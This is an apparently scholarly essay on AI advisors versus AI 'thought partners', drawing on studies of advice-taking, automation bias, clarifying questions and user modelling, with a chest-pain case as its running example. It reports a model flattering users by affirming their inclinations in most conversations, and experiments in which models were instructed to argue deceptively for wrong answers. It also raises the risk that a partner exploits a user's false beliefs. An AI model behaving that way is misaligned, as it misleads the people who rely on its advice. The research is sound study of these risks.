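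People can like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI advisor as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, and it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

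There is a possible reason in the chat logs. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When it named a figure in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. It affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. It never challenged anyone outright, and the human advisors hardly ever did. There is no correct amount to donate, so this may be harmless tact. But if an AI advising a doctor about chest pain did the same, it would only restate the doctor's own opinion in better words.

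AI advice does influence people's decisions in other settings. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which most participants changed their investments in the direction the AI recommended. They still gave considerable weight to their first judgment, as people do with human advice, and made further changes the AI had not suggested. They ended up with different levels of risk but no detectable improvement in returns for the risk they took.

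The moral-advice study poses a bigger problem for the advisor model. It found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with a justification. Giving reasons is supposed to let the decider reject advice that rests on bad reasoning. If advice without reasons is just as influential, people may be responding simply to having received an answer.

### What the doctor has to supply

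The person deciding must be able to tell good advice from bad, and she must still form her own judgment. Laws that require human oversight assume she does both, but in the emergency department she can fail at either even when the paperwork shows no problem.

Suppose the doctor examines the man with chest pain and estimates a 20 per cent chance of something dangerous before she opens the system's recommendation. The system estimates 4 per cent and recommends discharge, citing the two normal test results. She settles on 8 per cent, a weight on advice of (8 − 20)/(4 − 20), or 0.75, and sends him home. She has formed her own view and considered a second one, as the advisor model requires. But the system did not account for the early blood test and the signs of a clot. Everything it cited was true, so nothing on the screen looked wrong, and its advice moved her away from a better estimate.

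To see the fault, she would have had to think of the timing herself, and then she would hardly have needed the advice. A defender can reply that checking is often easier than discovering, and that a timeline or an automatic flag would have shown her the problem with the blood test. For faults that nobody foresaw, designers have tried having the system explain its advice, or present the evidence for and against instead of a verdict.

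Underreliance is the opposite failure. Suppose the system warns of a clot, and the doctor remembers that it gave the same warning last week about a man who had pulled a muscle. If it flags everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, most of the people it flags may have no clot, so it can work as intended and still seem wrong most of the time. Dietvorst's participants rejected a model that was outperforming them, and a tired doctor who vividly remembers one false alarm could easily do the same. Experience won't necessarily correct her, because patients she discharges may go to another hospital or recover from something she never diagnosed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned to discount an unreliable language model only when they received feedback on its accuracy.

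The doctor may also fail to form her own judgment, which is harder to notice. In the laboratory, participants must give an estimate before they see any advice. Hospital software may put its recommendation at the top of the record, where the doctor reads it before she sees the patient. She then asks him the questions that fit a discharge, hears nothing alarming, and writes that she agrees. Because she never made an initial estimate, the weight she gave the advice can't be calculated, and the record shows two opinions in favour of discharge when there was only one.

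The benefit of a second opinion depends on its being separate from the first. Bailey and colleagues note that averaging usually helps if the estimates are independent. If two equally good judges make errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average of their estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth when the correlation is 0.8, which is easy to imagine if the doctor read the machine's view before forming hers. The hospital could copy the experimenters and have her enter her own estimate before the system shows its recommendation. This would take her perhaps a minute for each of her twelve patients, but at one in the morning she might well enter any number just to reach the next screen.

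## The case for AI as a partner in thinking

An advisor can improve the doctor's answer to her question without showing her that she should have asked a different question. Advocates of the partner model point out that a good colleague often helps before there is an answer to compare, by noticing that the question is too narrow or that the other person has misunderstood something. To do this, a machine must keep track of what its user wants and believes as well as the facts of the case.

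### Five kinds of joint thinking

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) set out this view in detail in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They use "thought partner" for any entity, human or machine, that works with someone to advance some part of their thinking. They describe five modes of this work, without claiming the list is complete. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

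| Mode | What the partners do | What is still hard | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Make joint decisions and help with each other's goals | Inferring goals reliably | Choosing which test to do first |
| Learning | Solve problems together and find gaps in knowledge | Setting problems of the right difficulty | Going over why an early troponin test can mislead |
| Deliberation | Debate, review and look for consensus | Keeping opinions diverse and reasoning checkable | Arguing about whether the man is safe at home |
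| Sensemaking | Fit scattered evidence together | Handling ever more data while staying true to the facts | Connecting the flight, the calf and the pain |
| Creation | Brainstorm, design and criticise ideas | Producing varied ideas in a consistent style | Drafting advice on when he should come back |

A doctor could benefit from an answer machine in all five modes, so the modes alone do not define a partner. Collins and colleagues distinguish a partner by its relationship to its user, and they set three requirements for that relationship.

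"You understand me" means that the machine grasps the user's goals, plans, limited time and attention, and beliefs, including false ones. It should treat an expert, a layperson and a child differently. "I understand you" means that the machine behaves and communicates in ways the user can follow. "We understand the world" means that the machine is accurate and that it and the user share a picture of the task. A troponin analyser can be accurate though it has no information about the doctor using it, and a flattering chatbot may read the doctor very well but be wrong about the patient.

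None of this requires the machine to pass for a person. Collins and colleagues distinguish human-centred machines from human-like ones, and they want a clear line between people and machines even when the machine talks. They also note that "teammate", unlike "tool", implies an equal footing. Shneiderman could accept much of this, since he too wanted systems that users can understand.

### Working out what someone wrongly believes

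Developers usually try to improve a language model by training it on more human text and feedback. Collins and colleagues grant that this produces fluent imitations of human behaviour but doubt that it reliably produces reasoning about the world and other minds. They propose building explicit models of the user with Bayesian inference, a method of revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses according to how well each predicts the evidence.

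Suppose a programmer sorts the prices 5, 20 and 100 in JavaScript, whose standard sort function treats numbers as text by default. She gets 100, 20, 5, because the character 1 comes before 2, and 2 before 5. She then asks her AI system how to reverse a list. If the system is only an answer machine, it gives her the code, the list now reads 5, 20, 100, and the problem seems to be solved.

A partner would consider why she asked. She may wrongly believe that the function sorts from largest to smallest, or she may know that it sorts as text and have some other reason for reversing the list. Say that the machine starts by giving the mistaken belief a probability of 0.3. It estimates that someone with that belief would ask for a reversal 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knew about the text sorting would ask for one only 10 per cent of the time, because she would normally ask how to sort by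 number instead. The probability that she is mistaken, given her request, is then:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Her request has raised the probability that she holds this belief from 30 to 77 per cent, although she never stated it. The machine can now warn her that her program will fail as soon as somebody adds a price of 3, because the list would come out as 5, 3, 20, 100. This warning is more useful to her than instructions for reversing a list.

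WatChat, a system that Collins and colleagues describe, helps programmers who ask why their code produced a surprising result. It represents each possible understanding of the programming language as a small program in which misconceptions are bugs. It then searches for the bug that would explain what the programmer expected, and writes an explanation to correct that misconception. Teachers could use the same method in reverse to design questions that expose misconceptions.

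Another system, CLIPS, infers people's goals. When a cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", CLIPS can infer that the cook is making pizza and choose the vegetables accordingly. A language model estimates how likely a person with each possible goal would be to say that sentence, and a planning method works out which actions would serve the goal. The proposal therefore uses language models for only part of the reasoning.

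An explicit model of the user lets people inspect and correct what the machine has inferred about them. It also gives the machine a probability to use when deciding whether it has enough information to speak. But the machine can only consider hypotheses that are in its model. Programmers have catalogued JavaScript's traps thoroughly, but nobody has a list of all the ways a tired doctor can misread a patient. Collins and colleagues suggest that language models could help supply the missing knowledge. Their paper offers case studies but doesn't directly test whether an explicit user model works better than a strong language model simply told to look for misunderstandings. They also say that no medical system yet meets their requirements.

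A machine that knows what its user wrongly believes could exploit the belief instead of correcting it. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that models of people can be used to mislead, manipulate or watch them, and that a partner might seem to be on the user's side while serving somebody more powerful. They also worry that people will rely too much on such partners and lose the habit of critical thinking. They look for a remedy mostly outside the conversation, in what they call infrastructure. For example, a hospital might decide whether the doctor or the machine considers a case first, or send some questions only to the doctor when she has been relying on the system too much.

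### What teammates owe one another

Long before language models could hold a conversation, Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus gave a formal account of what a program must do to collaborate. Their paper, *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), extended a theory called SharedPlans. They argued that a joint plan is more than two individual plans added together. The partners must share a goal and a rough method, and each must believe that the other shares them. Each must intend to do their own part and also intend that the other succeeds. The second intention gives them a reason to stay out of the other's way and to help with work that isn't theirs. They can start with a partial plan and fill in the steps as they go.

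This last kind of intention separates a partner from a contractor. A contractor hired to fetch test results has finished once the doctor has them, but a partner who notices that the nurse drew the blood too early has a reason to say so, because the doctor's part of the work is about to go wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for shared activity make it hard to settle whether a machine can intend anything. Engineers can still treat the theory as a specification of how a collaborating program should behave.

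*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004), draws on studies of people at work. It argues that team members enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep their coordination from breaking down. Under this compact, a member who cannot do their part, or no longer means to, has to tell the others. The challenges also include letting others redirect the machine, making its status and intentions visible, negotiating over goals, and managing attention.

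Team members also need common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. They can lack it even when nobody says anything false. The doctor might assume that the machine has read the nurse's notes, when it has summarised only the laboratory results. It reports that troponin is normal, she takes this to mean that the result is normal given the timing, and neither corrects the other.

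Mutual predictability means that each member of a team can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan their own work. This is harder to achieve with a machine that adapts, a difficulty that Klein and colleagues recognised and that Shneiderman had already seen in Maes's agents. The doctor needs to know what sort of problem the machine will raise and what it will leave to her, but she doesn't need to predict its every sentence.

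In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot steered against the resulting pull without warning the crew, who did not realise how close it was to the limit of what it could correct. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback for such cases. A human copilot holding the controls would probably have remarked that the plane kept pulling to one side.

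A language model can fail in the same way by summarising a patient's record without mentioning that it couldn't read two scanned pages. Telling it to disclose such gaps helps only if it can detect them, and the doctor needs time to read the disclosures. Klein and colleagues included limiting the effort spent on coordination among their ten challenges, because a teammate who reports everything is hardly better than a silent one.

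### When to act, ask or stay silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a way to combine the direct control that Shneiderman favoured with the automation that Maes favoured. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it could set up the appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

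The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the action, and take these illustrative values:

| Machine's choice | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ask | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth less than acting when the user wants the action, because answering the question takes time. When the user doesn't want it, a needless question does less harm than a needless action. The expected utilities are:

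- act: *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5
- ask: 0.7*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* − 0.1
- stay silent: 0

The machine should ask rather than stay silent when 0.8*p* − 0.1 is greater than 0, so when *p* is above 0.125. It should act rather than ask when 1.5*p* − 0.5 is greater than 0.8*p* − 0.1, so when *p* is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If it could not ask, it would act whenever *p* was above one third. Being able to ask therefore leads it to check before acting when *p* is between one third and 0.57, and to raise possibilities it would otherwise have kept to itself when *p* is between 0.125 and one third.

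These thresholds depend heavily on the values. If the penalty for an unwanted action is 5 instead of 0.5, as it might be when the machine orders a drug, the machine should act without asking only if *p* is above 0.94. If the penalty for a needless question is above 0.35, asking is never the best choice, and the machine should either act or keep quiet. The penalty may well be that high when the question interrupts a doctor with eleven other patients.

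Silence can be worth less than zero, though. If the machine fails to mention a clot that the doctor would have wanted to hear about, the value might be −10. Asking then beats silence whenever *p* is above about 0.9 per cent, so a machine following the rule would ask about almost everything. Hospitals already have a similar problem with drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. OpenAI saw the same kind of danger in constant requests for approval. The machine would therefore have to count how much each question reduces the doctor's attention to later ones.

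Horvitz also considered timing and designed LookOut to do less when it was less certain. It estimated how long a user needed to read a message before it offered help, and if it couldn't tell exactly when a meeting was meant to happen, it could still open the calendar to about the right time. This worked because LookOut had only one kind of job. A conversational partner could raise any of thousands of points, and nobody can assign a value to each one. Its *p* is also harder to define. The doctor, for example, may not want to hear about clots at one in the morning, but she would if she knew about the man's flight.

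### Why language models answer when they could ask

Developers often have people compare several replies to the same message, then train a language model to produce more replies like the ones they preferred. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi (2024) suspected that this method explains why models settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. The people comparing the replies do not see how the conversation continues, so a clarifying question can look like a failure to answer.

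Suppose a user asks for a short speech for Sam's leaving party but doesn't say whether Sam is a close friend or a manager she barely knows. The model guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the right speech is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Someone who judges only the first reply might give a finished speech 0.6 on average and a question about Sam 0.3, because there is no speech to read yet. Training on those scores teaches the model to write the speech without asking.

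Asking becomes the better choice when the whole conversation is counted. The question leads to the right speech, minus perhaps 0.1 for the trouble of answering, so it is worth 0.9. Writing the speech at once is worth 0.8 if the user corrects every wrong guess and a corrected speech is worth 0.5 after the delay. If she never corrects a wrong guess and a wrong speech is worth nothing, writing at once is worth only 0.6. These numbers are invented, and others could favour writing at once. If the model almost always interprets a request correctly, a question would be a nuisance.

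Language models seem to ask too few questions in real conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) found that models were a third as likely as people to initiate clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns.

In *CollabLLM*, Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to change what the training rewards. Their method takes a possible reply and has a second language model, which plays a user with a goal, continue the conversation for several turns. It scores the simulated conversations on how well the task went, how much text it took and how interactive the model was, as judged by another language model. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply. A clarifying question can therefore earn a high reward if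 it leads to a better document or program several messages later.

The team tested the method on writing documents, coding and mathematics. Task performance was on average 18.5 per cent better than that of the comparison models, and language-model judges rated interactivity 46.3 per cent higher. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and users spent 10.4 per cent less time. The human results deserve more weight than the interactivity ratings, because the training had rewarded the model for scoring well with a similar language-model judge.

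These results do not quite show that CollabLLM is a partner. The simulated user's goal stays fixed, so training rewards the model for discovering and serving that goal, but not for showing the user that it was a poor one. A model trained this way might ask the doctor several good questions about which heart-attack score she prefers and never mention the clot. Satisfaction and speed also don't measure whether the user did any thinking, so an answer machine that learns what people want before it answers could score very well on both.

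Another problem is that simulated users tend to be easier to work with than real ones. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Tarek Naous, Philippe Laban and colleagues trained a model on real conversations to write as users do. GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when an assistant model was prompted to play the user, but 57.4 per cent when the trained model played the user. Laban and another team had already reported in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) that performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when models received a task's details over several messages instead of all at once. A partner has to work with details that arrive late, because much of its job is to draw them out.

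Training can still improve agents. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Weiwei Sun, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for finishing the task, asking useful questions and adapting to the user's preferences. On their own tests, the trained agents scored an average of 21.6 points higher than GPT-5, a much larger commercial model. Those tests also used simulated users, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so the result is better evidence of what the reward can teach than of what current commercial models can do.

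### Anthropic's collaborator

A company that sells a general-purpose model has to decide how much of this behaviour it wants. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and conduct the company intends for its model, Claude. In the 21 January 2026 edition, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that future models will solve problems that have gone unsolved for generations, "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". This hope concerns civilisation as a whole and gives little guidance on an ordinary request to fix a program.

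Askell and colleagues distinguish what someone asks for from the goal behind it. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt it. In Horvitz's terms, Claude needs less confidence to mention a problem than to act on it.

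Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, the same reply may not help her. Claude can give emotional support to a person who turns to it, but it should show that it cares about her having other support too. Anthropic also thinks it can be healthy to depend on a source one cannot easily check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and people's trust would change if it weren't.

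What the user would endorse on reflection is a sensible standard, but Claude can only infer it from what she says, and people in a hurry say little. The doctor would probably be happy on reflection to hand over the arithmetic of a risk score and unhappy to hand over the choice of what to rule out, but the two requests might look the same to Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it says Claude is central to its commercial success, though it also says it does not want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest.

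The collaborator has little authority to act alone. Anthropic considers a case in which Claude, during a task, finds evidence that the company using it is running a massive fraud. A human employee might call the authorities, but Anthropic wants Claude to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour and to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue. It argues that Claude often lacks context, cannot always verify what it sees, may be the target of deception, and could repeat the same mistake across many conversations. It also wants Claude to raise doubts before starting a task if possible, like a surgeon who declines an operation instead of stopping halfway.

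Two of the smaller provisions closely fit Klein's account of teamwork. Claude should say when it is helping with only part of a task rather than quietly do worse work, and it should not check in more often than a simple task requires. Anthropic expects to give Claude more room for independent judgment as trust grows, and it concedes that the model may not always behave as the document describes. For now, the role described for Claude is closer to OpenAI's "conscientious employee" than the contrast between tool and collaborator suggests, since both companies want their models to speak up and then, in most cases, let the user decide.

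### Whether an imitation is enough

Sceptics reply that language models only imitate a partner. They argue that models trained on millions of conversations in which colleagues ask thoughtful questions can produce thoughtful-sounding questions without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. Collins and colleagues share part of this doubt, which is why they want explicit models of the user.

Some experiments supported the sceptics. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who cannot see inside should think the bag holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, predicted this correctly. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. The model still predicted that the person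 would believe the label, as if it had learned the story's usual ending.

*SimpleToM*, a 2024 paper by Yuling Gu, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues, describes a subtler weakness. In one story, a shopper takes a closed can of crisps to the till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. Leading models could usually tell that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the can. A partner needs the second ability, because knowing that the doctor has missed something helps little unless the machine acts on it. Those models are now old, but better scores on the same stories would prove little, since later models may have seen them in training.

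The functional reply is that anything that does a partner's jobs is a partner. By this standard, a machine that does those jobs reliably in new situations has taken on a share of the task responsibility, even if nothing in it resembles human understanding. This does not make the machine answerable for anything. The standard is still demanding for developers, because an imitation that works only in familiar cases fails it.

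A hospital could test this without settling the philosophical questions. It could give the system pairs of records that differ in one fact, such as whether the nurse drew the blood one hour or seven hours after the pain began. If the system asks about the timing in both cases, it has learned to sound like a careful colleague. But if it asks only about the early sample, and drops the matter once the doctor says she has ordered a second one, it has done a colleague's job on that point.

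## Whether people can tell when to rely on AI advice

The advisor model gives the doctor the final say partly so that she can catch the machine's mistakes. Engineers and psychologists, mostly in aviation and industrial control, were asking whether people can do this long before chatbots existed.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, describes three ways people go wrong with automated systems. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect it, often after too many false alarms. Designers and managers abuse it when they automate a job without considering the effect on the people who do the rest of the work.

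Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested the first of these in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students in a simulated flight task monitored gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced when something needed their attention. The gauges were always right, while the aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when the gauges contradicted it (errors of commission). Students with only the gauges did better. Both kinds of error are forms of automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information.

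The doctor with the chest-pain patient can make either error. If the system's output omits the time of the blood test and so she never checks it, she makes an error of omission. If the system recommends discharge and she agrees, although the nurse's notes in front of her contain evidence against it, she makes an error of commission. Recent experiments with language models mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily have a model give a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. It is much harder to count what people overlooked because a model didn't mention it, so there is less evidence on errors of omission, which worry advocates of the partner model most.

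### Two rates instead of one

How often someone follows advice says little about her judgment, since she may be following the good advice or the bad. Max Schemmer, Niklas Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore used two rates. Both require the person to answer once before she sees the advice and again afterwards:

- relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which she switches to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right
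- relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always relied on AI advice appropriately would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always followed the advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 70 cases, and she switches to its answer in 63 of them, a rate of 63/70 = 0.90. It is wrong in the other 30, and she keeps her own answer in 9 of them, a rate of 9/30 = 0.30. Deciding case by case gives her 63 + 9 = 72 correct answers, only two more than the 70 she would have had by always accepting the AI's answer.

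If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *r* is her relative AI reliance and *s* her relative self-reliance, the share she gets right is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*. This beats plain obedience only when

(1 − *p*)*s* > *p*(1 − *r*)

The left side is what she gains by resisting bad advice (0.09 in the example), and the right side is what she loses by resisting good advice (0.07). If the hospital buys a better system that is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, and her two rates stay the same, she gets 72 + 6 = 78 right. Her judgment is no worse than before, but it now leads to two more wrong decisions for her patients than always following the system would.

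The two rates would add up to 1 for a person who switched at random, however often she switched. If she switched in 90 per cent of disagreements, she would score 0.90 and 0.10, and if she switched in half of them, she would score 0.50 and 0.50. A sum above 1, such as the doctor's 1.20, means that the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

### Learning from an advisor's record

People can decide whether to trust advice by remembering how accurate the advisor has been. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people do this with a language model. Participants first answered 30 deliberately hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first experiment, they got 49 per cent right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which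 answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the advisor's answer to that fifth question. A dash means the experiment did not include that kind of advisor.

| Experiment | Advisor had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
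|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chat, with feedback | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: chat, no feedback | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: chat, with feedback | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: chat, no feedback | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3: bare hint, with feedback | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3: bare hint, no feedback | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4: chat, with feedback | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: human advisor, with feedback | 51 | 45 | – |

Participants who got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation, followed the advisor more if it had a good record. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48 and 38 per cent in the third experiment is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that bad advisors are more persuasive. That experiment assigned feedback at random, so the feedback almost certainly caused participants to take the advisor's record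 into account.

The third experiment was also the hardest test. In the first two, the last question was one the participant was unsure about, so they had little reason to resist the advice. In the third, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Of the participants who had seen the model fail four times, 79 per cent kept their correct answer, compared with only 33 per cent of those who had seen it succeed four times. These percentages directly measure relative self-reliance.

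People correctly learned from feedback that one advisor was reliable and the other wasn't. But the feedback did not help them notice that the reliable one was now wrong, and two thirds of them gave up an answer they had been nearly certain of. A doctor needs to know how often an advisor is right, but also needs the separate skill of recognizing when it is wrong.

A bare hint, which stated an answer without reasons, moved far fewer people than a conversation did (17 per cent against 42 overall). In the fourth experiment, some participants talked online with another participant who tried to persuade them, and others talked with GPT-5. Across all the questions, people ended up with the position their advisor was arguing for 83 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with a human. A good record helped the model considerably but hardly helped the humans, perhaps because people who happen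 to be right often explain themselves badly, as when one claimed that helium "makes it defy gravity".

On the last question of that experiment, the advisor was right for about half the participants, so both of Schemmer's rates can be calculated. They were 0.78 and 0.37 with GPT-5, for a sum of 1.15, and 0.65 and 0.67 with human advisors, for a sum of 1.32. People seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad when it came from humans than when it came from GPT-5, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the human advisors were poor at defending false answers, especially ones they had themselves rejected at the start.

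Participants could sometimes detect a falsehood unaided. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record could not distort the comparison. When participants began 90 per cent confident, the models did about 17 percentage points better arguing for the truth than against it. When participants began 50 per cent confident, the difference was only about one point. So people resist bad advice best on questions where they already feel sure of the answer, and they presumably seldom ask for advice on those. Even when participants were at least 90 per cent confident in an answer, they were wrong 45 per cent of the time.

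More surprisingly, people sometimes followed an advisor they rated as unreliable. In the first experiment, participants gave the always-wrong model an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent of them had just taken its advice. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no less likely to follow it. People who enjoy effortful thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were slightly less likely to do so.

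Unlike ordinary assistants, these advisors were instructed to persuade, and participants were not paid for correct answers, so the experiments probably exaggerate how often a normal chatbot talks people out of correct answers. They are better evidence that people do not learn how good an advisor is just by talking to it.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people an AI assistant that they could use or ignore. They start from psychology's familiar division between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and add AI as a System 3 outside the head. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own judgment. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a step but keeps reasoning, and from automation bias, which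 they treat as particular errors rather than a broader habit of dependence.

The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

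In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Another 238 could consult the assistant and did so on slightly more than half the puzzles. They got 71.0 per cent right where it was accurate and 31.5 per cent right where it was faulty. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone (77 against 65 out of 100), and those who received more faulty answers were not noticeably less confident.

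The 79.8 per cent figure probably includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach unaided. Somebody who thought "ten cents", asked the assistant and read "ten cents" counts as following bad advice. The loss of accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all the puzzles. People consulted the assistant on only 52.8 per cent of them, so this amounts to about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 consultations (14.3/0.528, assuming that the chat window made no difference to people who left it shut). That is a serious loss, but it also suggests that in most of the 80 in every 100 consultations where people followed the assistant, they would have been wrong without it.

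Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer. They pooled the trials in which people consulted a faulty assistant, and classed 73.2 per cent as surrender because the person gave its answer, 19.7 per cent as offloading because the person rejected its answer and was right, and the rest as failed attempts to override it. The surrender figure therefore includes people who worked through the explanation line by line and were taken in by it, but omits those who copied a correct answer without reading it. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the two researchers argue that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

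In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group, and followed slightly more of the good advice (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). The share of good advice followed plus the share of bad advice rejected was 1.35 with money and feedback, and 1.08 without. These are not quite Schemmer's rates, because participants did not record an answer before seeing the advice. They suggest that people barely told good advice from bad without money and feedback, and were clearly better at it with them, although even then they accepted more than half of the bad advice.

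### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who can't judge a piece of advice can decline to answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. A doctor who isn't sure, for example, may admit a patient for observation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose these details because people rarely write about them online, so a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed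 on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't measure how often a current assistant would give it.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. The second experiment replaced the live model with recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as it does above many search results, and the figures were 35 and 1 per cent.

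People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without money at stake, they were correct 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without AI. Some people with AI must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the AI had made up. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 out of 100 without AI to about 76 with it.

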